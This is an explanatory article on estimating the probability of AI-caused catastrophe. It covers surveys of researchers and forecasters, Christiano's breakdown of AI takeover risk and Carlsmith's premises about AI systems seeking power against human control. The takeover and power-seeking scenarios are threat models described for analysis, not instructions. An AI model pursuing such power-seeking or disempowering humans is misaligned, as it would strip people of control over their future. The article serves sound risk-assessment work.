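# Estimating the probability of AI-caused catastrophe, and interpreting a changing estimate

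## What does a stated probability of AI catastrophe mean?

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) often state a personal probability that it will cause a catastrophe, informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". "Doom" usually means an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers, company heads, forecasters and journalists quote enormously different figures. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists several, including 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The figures differ partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they are answering different questions under the same name.

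### A probability for something that can happen only once

Many familiar probabilities are frequencies. An insurer who puts the yearly chance of a house fire at one in 400 has counted houses and fires. Nobody can do this for AI catastrophe, since none has happened and human extinction could happen only once. A stated p(doom) is a subjective probability, also called a credence. It is a number from 0 to 1 (or 0% to 100%) for how strongly a person believes, given what they know, that the catastrophe will happen. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* notes that a figure of 20% does not mean that doom has occurred in 20% of some set of similar cases, and that the word "doom" does not imply that catastrophe is inevitable.

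A 10% degree of belief can be defined by the bets a person would accept, an approach that Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A person with a credence of 10% considers $10 a fair price, so they would gladly buy the ticket at $8 or sell it at $12. Their prices must also be consistent with each other. Someone who pays $10 for a ticket on the event and $95 for a ticket against it spends $105 on a pair that pays exactly $100, and so loses $5 whatever happens. Prices that follow the rules of probability avoid such a guaranteed loss, which is why a person who gives a catastrophe a 10% probability should give 90% to its not happening.

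A person can measure their credence in an AI catastrophe by comparing it with a random draw. This works better than a bet when the catastrophe is human extinction, because the winner could not collect. Their credence is 10% if they are exactly as confident that the catastrophe will happen as they are that a blind draw from an urn of 100 balls, ten of them red, would produce a red ball. If the catastrophe seems likelier than that, they can imagine more of the 100 balls being red until the two seem equally likely. The number of red balls is then their credence as a percentage.

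A stated probability describes the information of the person who states it. Suppose someone tosses a coin and covers it with a hand. The coin has already landed, but an onlooker can sensibly give 50% to heads while someone who peeked gives 100% or 0%, and neither has made a mistake. Likewise, two researchers can give 5% and 50% for the same catastrophe without either being in error, and a researcher's estimate can rise because she read something, even though the danger hasn't changed.

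A stated probability may still have little basis. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, put his own figure at 10% to 20% in August 2026 and told CNN, as Scribner reported, that anyone estimating such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". These statements are consistent, because "10% to 20%" conveys the strength of a gut feeling better than "quite worried" does. A listener can learn from the figure what Hinton believes, but needs a separate reason to believe the same.

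### What a bare number leaves open

Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists several questions that people answer when asked for their p(doom). They include the probability that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, the probability that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and the probability that we die shortly after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) or of superintelligence (AI far beyond people). King estimated that there were about ten more. The questions differ mainly in the outcome, the deadline, the condition, and whose opinions went into the figure.

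Extinction is the narrowest outcome in common use. Disempowerment is broader and means that humanity permanently loses control over its future, whether or not people survive. Both are existential catastrophes. Several forecasting studies instead use an event in which more than 10% of living people die within five years, which this text calls a ten-percent catastrophe. Humanity might recover from such an event. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population and leaves recovery possible, and existential when humanity could never regain its full potential. Their threshold counts people affected, while the forecasting studies count deaths, so two "10%" thresholds can refer to different events.

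A stated probability of catastrophe can depend heavily on which outcome the speaker has in mind. A commenter on the discussion forum LessWrong imagined a man who thinks AI is 95% likely to take control from humanity but only 5% likely to kill everyone. When asked for his p(doom), he answers "about 5%", and his listener wrongly concludes that he thinks humanity will probably stay in control.

The deadline matters because risk accumulates over time. If the risk were a steady 1% a year, the probability of catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, over ten years and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, over a hundred. Two people who agreed on the annual risk would therefore report very different numbers if one had the decade in mind and the other the century. People also choose different starting points. Some count from today and others from when someone builds sufficiently powerful AI, which may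 be decades away or may never happen. Deadline and outcome often change together. For example, another LessWrong commenter gives 60% to doom with no date and 10% to extinction by 2050.

Then there is the condition. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true, and many p(doom) figures are silently conditional on someone building advanced AI. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *Stop talking about p(doom)* proposed splitting the number in two. If the catastrophe can come only through AGI, then

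p(doom) = p(AGI) × p(doom | AGI),

where the upright bar reads "given". A person who gives AGI a 50% chance this century, and doom a 20% chance if AGI arrives, ends up at 10%. So does a person who is certain of AGI and gives doom a 10% chance after it. They agree on the product and on nothing else. Some speakers do state the condition: Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK government's AI safety institute, gave 50% in October 2026 for the case where someone creates superintelligence.

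A stated probability may also depend on an assumption about what people do about the danger. Someone may believe that catastrophe is 80% likely if nobody acts, that effective action would remove the risk entirely, and that such action is 75% likely. Their overall probability is 0.25 × 80%, or 20%. They may well say 80% in a speech urging action, but they should say 20% in a forecasting survey. A reader who saw both figures would be wrong to conclude that the person had changed their mind.

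The last gap is between an inside view, based on one's own model of how events would unfold, and an all-things-considered estimate, which also takes account of other people's opinions and one's own possible errors. In June 2024 Hinton put his independent impression above 50%, but his estimate after allowing for what others think was 10% to 20%. Depending on which figure is quoted, he seems either to expect disaster or to think it unlikely but far from negligible.

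### One person's numbers: Paul Christiano in April 2023

Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, published a post titled "My views on 'doom'" on 27 April 2023. He wrote it largely because he had quoted a few numbers on a podcast and seen people misinterpret them. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, a forum post, reproduces the full breakdown of his estimates at the time and turns them into diagrams.

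| Outcome | Probability | How it divides |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% from AI systems that humans build; 7% from smarter AI that those systems build in turn |
| Most humans die within 10 years of the building of powerful AI | 20% | 11% through AI takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly ruins its future within 10 years of the building of powerful AI | 46% | 22% AI takeover; 9% mass death without takeover; 15% other ways |

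"Powerful" here means capable enough to make human labour obsolete. The 15% for other ways covers people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia, or making unwise commitments during a period of very fast technological change.

The rows overlap, so adding them all up would double-count some outcomes. The 22% for takeover includes the 11% for mass death through takeover, so the third row adds only the 9% for mass death that happens some other way. The total probability of a ruined future is therefore 22 + 9 + 15 = 46%. Only 20 of those 46 points involve the death of most people within the decade. In the other 26, most people are still alive at the end of it. Half of the takeover probability, 11 of 22 points, involves mass death in that period.

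So Christiano could truthfully have answered 15%, 20%, 22% or 46% when asked for his p(doom) in the spring of 2023. In March of that year, the blogger Scott Alexander listed him at 10% to 20% in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023). Public lists of p(doom) figures now tend to list him at 50%, rounded from 46%. One reader of the April post, who put the probability of a ruined future at 80% to 90%, had assumed that Christiano's figure was closer to 20% than to 50%, and found that their views were closer than he had thought.

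Christiano clarified some of this in replies to readers. His estimates took into account people's best efforts to prevent the outcome. If nobody made any effort to avoid takeover, he put the probability of takeover by human-built AI at about 50%, compared with 15% in his post. He was uneasy with the 50% figure because he doubted that "no effort" described a coherent situation, given that a company that makes its product behave well for commercial reasons is already making some effort. He thought nearly all the takeover risk fell within ten years of powerful AI, but had not tried to separate out the rest. Because the ten years start when powerful AI exists, converting the 20% into a probability for 2050 also requires knowing when he expected such AI to arrive.

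A commenter on *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* also objected to the boundary of the third row, arguing that futures do not divide neatly into good ones and irreversibly ruined ones. An immortal dictator might rule for a thousand years and then give way to something excellent. That future would not be good, but the loss would not be permanent either, so a person's probability of "doom" depends on whether they count such a future as doom.

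Christiano asked readers to treat his figures as having "0.5 significant figures", and said that on different days he might answer 50%, 66% or 33%, usually with no new evidence behind the change. That 33-point range is wider than the 26-point gap between his figures for mass death and for a ruined future. He added that only the 15% had much to do with his day job, and that he did not recommend that anyone defer even to that figure.

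### The history of the term

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a sceptical LessWrong comment from May 2009. Tim Tyler, a programmer, asked why p(doom) had been "so consistently overestimated", and suggested that predicting the end of the world was a good way to get attention. He meant the end of the world from any cause. Complaints that "doom" was vague followed within a year. *Disambiguating Doom*, a LessWrong post from no later than April 2010, separated five things the word might mean: the death of billions, human extinction, the loss of much of the future's moral value, a small total number of observers across all of history, and a failure ever to colonise the stars. The post showed that some of these could happen without others. An eternal dystopia would destroy the future's value without extinction, and an AI that converted the galaxy into paperclips would end humanity but still,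 in the relevant sense, colonise the stars.

The abbreviation then rarely appeared until late 2021, when the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used it in a published conversation with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation long known for its pessimism about AI. It is unclear whether Shah got it from Tyler or coined it independently. The abbreviation spread widely in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, as Hinton and his fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio began to warn the public about AI, and by then it nearly always meant doom from AI.

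Stated probabilities of AI catastrophe reached the general news in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems act on human goals and values), replied publicly that Coxon was right. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

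Hubinger's statement is more definite than most because it specifies both an outcome, the death of all humans, and a deadline, ten years from 2026. His colleague Samuel Marks, writing the same night, spoke of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" in the next few years and gave no number. But Hubinger's ">10%" is only a lower bound, consistent with believing 11% or 60%, and he did not say whether he had adjusted his view towards other people's. He also attached no condition, but Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reported a 10% chance "without proper safeguards". This changed the lower bound to a point estimate. It also made the forecast conditional on a lack of proper safeguards, whereas Hubinger's presumably allowed for whatever safeguards people will adopt. Maxwell also reported that Hubinger considers the risk from existing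 models low and is concerned about future systems that can improve themselves. His figure therefore depends heavily on how soon he expects such systems, and he gave no probability for their timing.

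## What numbers do experts, forecasters and the public give?

Hubinger's figure is one person's judgement. Several groups have asked many people the same written question, which specifies the outcome and usually the deadline. In October 2023 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). A year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with experts and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts). Hadshar described the AI results in a post written with the institute. The institute now also surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, and discussed its estimates of catastrophic risk in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

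In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk, surveyed attendees before the event. In late 2025 Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 separate risks from AI, for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The table gives the median, or middle, answer from each survey, except in the last row, which gives means.

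| Survey and date | Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | 1,321 researchers | AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | 661 researchers | Human inability to control AI causes the same outcome | None | 10% |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | 655 researchers | AI advances cause the same outcome | 100 years | 5% |
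| Tournament, June to October 2022 | 30 AI experts | Ten-percent catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 12% |
| Tournament, June to October 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Ten-percent catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 2.13% |
| Tournament, June to October 2022 | 29 AI experts | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament, June to October 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Expert panel, May to June 2026 | Experts from a panel of over 300 | Ten-percent catastrophe from AI | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.3%; 2%; 5% |
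| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 summit attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| Delphi study, late 2025 | 272 experts | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | 5 years | Means of 10% or more for 18 of 24 risks |

### How much the outcome matters

Estimates depend on the outcome being asked about, most clearly where the same people answered more than one question. The 2026 expert panel's median estimate for a ten-percent catastrophe by 2050 was 2%. Its median for a smaller event by the same date, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, was 62%, about 30 times higher.

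The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. The AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was a quarter of their median for a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity. For the superforecasters, the ratio was about 18%.

The Delphi study used a far lower threshold than the tournament did. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds, revising their answers after seeing each other's ratings and reasons. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds with a panel that, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, included academics, government policymakers, staff of national AI safety institutes and risk specialists from large companies. They defined "catastrophic" harm as, for example, more than a million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion. By comparison, a ten-percent catastrophe would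 kill over 800 million people at today's population. A single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion, which is also about the damage in the smaller event that the 2026 panel considered more likely than not by 2050.

The Delphi experts gave their highest probability of catastrophic harm, 21.5%, to AI systems with dangerous capabilities. They gave 16.6% to competitive dynamics, meaning a race between developers or states. The 24 figures don't add up to a total probability because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits at least two. The estimates assume that organisations and governments take no new measures against AI risks. With practical, cost-effective measures in place, the experts put only five of the 24 risks above 10%. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the definition of catastrophic harm could move individual risks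 above or below 10%.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The researchers' mean answer to the first question in the table was 16.2%, more than three times the median. A few high answers can raise the mean without changing the median. If five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60%, for example, their median is 5% and their mean is 16.2%. The median doesn't show how many researchers gave much higher answers. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

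Grace and colleagues assigned the three versions of the question at random, so comparing the answers also tests the effect of wording. Losing control of AI is only one way for AI advances to cause extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be the more probable of the two. Yet researchers asked about losing control gave a mean of 19.4% and a median of 10%, both higher than the answers to the broader question. The gap of 3.2 points between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference between random groups of this size), so chance is unlikely to explain it. The 2022 survey showed the same reversal, with means of 20.5% for losing control and 15.7% for the broader question. Each researcher answered only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes a catastrophe easier to imagine.

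Adding a 100-year deadline, by contrast, made little difference. The mean fell to 14.4% and the median stayed at 5%. Either most researchers think any such catastrophe would happen within a century, or they paid little attention to the deadline.

Wording affected answers about timing even more. Some researchers estimated the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task. Others estimated the probability for particular years. The first format put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. When Grace and colleagues combined the formats, the 50% point was 2047 for all tasks but 2116 for all occupations, although an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks.

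It is also unclear how much of the 5% is for extinction itself. The question covers both extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), by the survey's lead researcher Katja Grace, lists as a limitation. Some respondents mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their written comments. A headline of "a 5% chance of extinction" may therefore overstate the median researcher's estimate of that risk.

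About 15% of the roughly 20,000 people invited took part, so those who answered may differ from those who did not. The invitation offered payment and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", which makes it less likely that worried researchers were keener to reply. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few unconcerned people can have dropped out when extinction came up. Grace found the same median, 5%, among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

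This is good evidence that a committed minority did not produce the 5%. It is weaker evidence about the 85% who did not answer, because people can decline for reasons unrelated to prior interest. Grace knows of a few who refused because of their opinions, and a tiny informal poll suggested that such people might make up around 10% of non-respondents.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey and discussed it alongside effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly focused on existential threats from AI. It reported critics' view that speculative scenarios distract from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. That objection is mainly about which questions deserve attention, so it could be right whether the true risk is 5% or 0.5%.

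These researchers' expertise may also not extend to AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to core AI safety concepts. Their estimates may therefore reflect general impressions of the technology. But restricting a survey to people who know the safety arguments well would over-represent those who found them convincing enough to study.

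AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. We can't infer a probability of catastrophe from this policy view. A researcher who puts the risk at 3% might support a slowdown because the stakes are high, while another who puts it at 30% might oppose one because they expect less careful developers to take the lead.

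### The 2022 tournament

The tournament gave people far more time and motivation than a survey does. Its 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various risks, worked through four stages from June to October 2022. They first made forecasts individually and wrote down their reasons. Later they joined teams that discussed the questions and wrote up the strongest arguments for high and low estimates. The institute paid people for accuracy and for persuading others.

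Nobody will know for decades whether a forecast for 2100 was accurate, so the institute rewarded participants for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say. It hoped that people who understand others' views well would also forecast well, but there is little evidence yet that this holds for long-term forecasts.

Participants with high scores tended to give lower risk estimates. The five AI experts in the top fifth of scorers gave a median of 3% for a ten-percent catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all 30 AI experts, but five people are too few to support a firm conclusion. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, and they are a small group whose members often discuss forecasts with each other.

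The two groups hardly converged. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. After months of argument, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was still about eight times the superforecasters'. For 2030 it was 200 times as high, at 0.02% against 0.0001%. Later writers sometimes drop the distinction between the groups. Saeri and colleagues, for example, describe 3% as the estimate of the tournament's forecasters, when it was the median of 29 AI experts.

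Different expectations about when AGI will arrive do not explain most of the disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts. In a follow-up survey, participants estimated the probability of human extinction by 2100, assuming AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1% and the AI experts' was 6%. Without that assumption, the same people's estimates for extinction from AI had been 0.225% and 2%. Assuming AGI therefore reduced the ratio between the two groups' estimates only from about nine to about six. The comparison is rough because the follow-up question did not specify that AI had to cause the extinction.

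People who gave high probabilities for AI risk also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risks. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from different views of how fragile the world is in general, which arguments about AI alone would not change.

In comments on the announcement, several participants gave more mundane reasons for the failure to converge. Most of their teammates were anonymous, replies could take over a week, and reading other people's hurried notes was hard work. One had wanted calls to explore disagreements properly. Written comments are a poor way to debate such a complicated subject, so the failure to converge is weaker evidence of an unbridgeable disagreement than it first seems.

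Selection may also have widened the gap. According to the comments, about 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter suggested that an expert who spends months debating the end of the world with strangers is probably unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI could cause it. Joining such a tournament is more ordinary for superforecasters.

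### Has the experts' estimate fallen since 2022?

The tournament's AI experts gave a ten-percent catastrophe by 2100 a 12% chance, and the median expert on the 2026 panel gave it 5%. The tournament's figure comes from 30 people in a pool with many effective altruists, while the panel has over 300 experts, including computer scientists, employees of AI companies, economists and a large group who work on AI policy. The median could differ this much even if no individual had changed their mind, so it would be wrong to read the lower figure as a fall.

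The figures for 2030 were 0.35% in 2022 and 0.3% in 2026, but the time remaining had shrunk from about eight years to four and a half, so the implied risk per year was higher in 2026. Finding out whether expert opinion has changed requires asking the same people the same question again, which a standing panel makes possible.

The panel's first report, in 2025, misstated what its experts had predicted. It stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the panellists had actually predicted what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose this scenario as the closest match to reality.

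A predicted share of votes is different from a probability. Two people who expect 30% of the panel to choose a scenario will both answer "30%", even if one is 51% sure and the other is 99% sure. Similarly, a candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. The institute corrected the report. The error mattered because anyone combining the panel's separate risk forecasts for slow and rapid progress needs a probability for each scenario, and could have mistaken the 23% for one.

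### Who is in the room

The 59 AI safety leaders gave the highest median in the table. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a mean of 34%, and nine gave 70% or more. The organisers noted that most people who work on existential risk have already decided that it deserves their careers. A commenter added that the guests came from one cluster of opinion within the field, leaving out much of academic machine learning and many campaigners for a pause in AI development.

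Their question could also be read in different ways. It did not require AI to be the cause, although comments suggest that many respondents had AI in mind. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and thought a future without humans in control might still be good. Another did not count it as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped the future after humans were gone. So some of the 25% may refer to futures that other respondents would not call catastrophic.

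Other groups have given very different answers to the researchers' question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean estimate of 50.5% among people surveyed before an event at Harvard University, compared with the researchers' 16.2%. People who choose to spend an evening on AI risk are probably more worried than most. But the Harvard survey also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, offered ranges to choose from, and took place over two years after the researchers' survey, so nobody can tell how much each difference contributed to the gap. The researchers' question produced an estimate of about 10% when given to 241 AI models, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

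### The public, and a test of the answer format

Opinion polls usually report the share of people who choose a phrase such as "somewhat likely". In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). A September 2026 poll found that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of this, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

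We cannot compare the 53% directly with the researchers' median of 5%, because the 53% is not a probability. The phrases also mean different things. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance could reasonably call that a moderate risk, given what is at stake, but would hardly call extinction "somewhat likely".

The public sometimes gives lower probabilities of harm than experts do. In the 2026 panel's survey, members of the public put the chance of the smaller harm event by 2050 at 35%, while the median expert put it at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%.

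Estimates can depend heavily on how the question is asked. Alongside the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed college graduates, mostly from the United States and Britain. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate of the risk of human extinction was 5%. Another group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower.

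The test changed both the examples and the format, so it is unclear which had the effect. Percentages may draw people towards whole numbers between 1 and 99, but the lightning example may equally have drawn them towards very small numbers. The low answer is also hard to believe. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes alone at 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000, which is about 650 times the graduates' estimate. The most likely explanation is that many of the graduates had no settled probability in mind and took their cue from the question.

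It is less clear that the same applies to experts. An employee of the institute was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be smaller in the tournament, because most of the experts had thought about the topic before and the superforecasters were used to working with probabilities. Grace, defending her own survey in the AI Impacts FAQ, argued that a researcher who meant 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. She also noted that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave answers similar to or somewhat higher than those of other researchers, which would be odd if people carelessly wrote 5% to mean "almost never" and corrected this after more thought.

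These are reasonable arguments that the researchers' 5% does not really mean one in a million. They give less support to the smallest figures, such as the superforecasters' 0.0001% for extinction by 2030. Grace knew of no replication of the test. Repeating it with experts, using common and rare examples in both formats, would show how much their estimates depend on how the question is asked.

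## How is an estimate built by breaking the catastrophe into steps?

Some people estimate the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by decomposition. They list the conditions that must all hold for the catastrophe to happen, give each one a probability, and multiply the probabilities. Readers can then see how these people reached their estimate, which they can't do with a survey answer of 5%.

Each probability has to assume that the earlier conditions hold. For three conditions A, B and C,

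p(A and B and C) = p(A) × p(B | A) × p(C | A and B).

Leaving out that assumption can change the answer a lot. Suppose it rains on 30% of days and thunders on 10%, and never thunders without rain. Multiplying 30% by 10% gives a 3% chance of a day with both. The true figure is 10%, because it thunders on a third of rainy days, and a third of 30% is 10%.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. He calls these APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. His argument has six premises and covers the period up to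 2070.

| Premise | Probability, if the rows above hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
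| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith based the 65% for feasibility on his own forecast of AI progress, informed by his colleagues' research. He expected strong incentives to build systems that plan, because planning helps with many tasks, but allowed that collections of specialised systems might do the same work. He found the difficulty of alignment harder to judge. A system that would not seek power in any situation seemed very hard to build, but developers only need one that behaves well in the situations it actually meets, and testing might expose many failures before release.

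If alignment proved that much harder, he thought the less responsible developers would probably deploy dangerous systems anyway and put pressure on the rest. But smaller accidents might serve as warnings, and companies have their own reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. Even after such a mistake, he gave humanity slightly better than even odds of keeping control. A trillion dollars is about six times the damage of Hurricane Katrina, which is far less than the harm of humanity losing control of the world.

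He rounded the result to 5% and said he would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that did not fit all six premises. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Modest changes to the probabilities have a large combined effect. If the first five each rise by ten percentage points and the last rises from 95% to 98%, the product is 12.4%. If they fall by the same amounts, it is 1.8%, about a seventh as much. A ten-point change to a low probability also has a larger effect on the product than the same change to a high one. Raising alignment difficulty from 40% to 50% multiplies the product by 1.25, while raising incentives from 80% to 90% multiplies it by 1.125.

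Carlsmith ran a similar test with low-end and high-end values for his premises, and the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he was thinking about.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the report, and Carlsmith collected their probabilities in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The overall estimates of 12 reviewers run from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. In 2023 the company Good Judgment put the same premises to a group of superforecasters, and Carlsmith reported their median answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table shows some of the differences.

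| Who | Feasible | Incentives | Alignment hard | $1 trillion damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no answer | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
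| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

The question about incentives caused little of the spread. Apart from Thorstad, every reviewer who answered it gave between 50% and 90%. Opinions differed far more on feasibility, alignment difficulty, the trillion-dollar failure and disempowerment. Thorstad's low total comes mostly from two answers, 0.1% for alignment difficulty and 0.5% for disempowerment. These two alone would make his estimate 32,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, and his other answers lower it further.

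Moderate disagreements about individual premises can also multiply into a large gap. Lifland's overall estimate is about 74 times Garfinkel's, though they never differ by more than a factor of five on any one premise.

Wallace and the anonymous engineer both ended at 2%, for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace doubted that anyone would build APS systems by 2070 but thought they would very probably do serious damage if alignment proved hard. The engineer expected the systems to be built but thought people would prevent the serious damage. If someone built APS systems tomorrow, Wallace's other answers would imply a risk of about 17%, while the engineer's would imply about 2.5%. Readers can see this difference in the estimates for each premise but not in the totals. Carlsmith's main reason for using numbers was to bring out such differences and make disagreement productive, and he asked readers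 to hold the figures themselves "very lightly".

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about feasibility, incentives and alignment, and much more optimistic about what would happen afterwards. They also gave only a 40% probability to the premise that permanent human disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith regards that as largely an ethical question, and he saw less reason to defer to forecasters on it. A single p(doom) would have combined this value judgement with their predictions about events.

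### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks people should not estimate this way. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains his objection using a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which makes about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

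Silver knew that each probability should assume success at the earlier stages. Yudkowsky argues that people rarely adjust enough when they only imagine that success. A candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, and therefore more likely to win the next two.

The same mistake can cause a large error in an estimate about AI. Suppose a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail, and each has a 10% chance of failing if the world handles AI competently and a 90% chance if it doesn't. If the two cases are equally likely, the chance that all three fail is the average of 0.1³ and 0.9³, which is 36.5%. Each safeguard on its own has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying the three 50% chances together gives only 12.5%. That figure is too low because one failure is strong evidence that the world is handling AI incompetently. The second safeguard has an 82% chance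 of failing if the first has failed, and the third has an 89% chance if both others have.

Yudkowsky also points out that people avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who never goes above 90% will give an event about 35% after splitting it into ten steps, even if every step is certain. A sceptic can lower the estimate just by adding steps. The listed steps are also often only one route to the outcome, so multiplying their probabilities leaves out the other routes. For example, Silver had listed a contested convention as the sixth stage, but Trump won enough delegates to avoid one.

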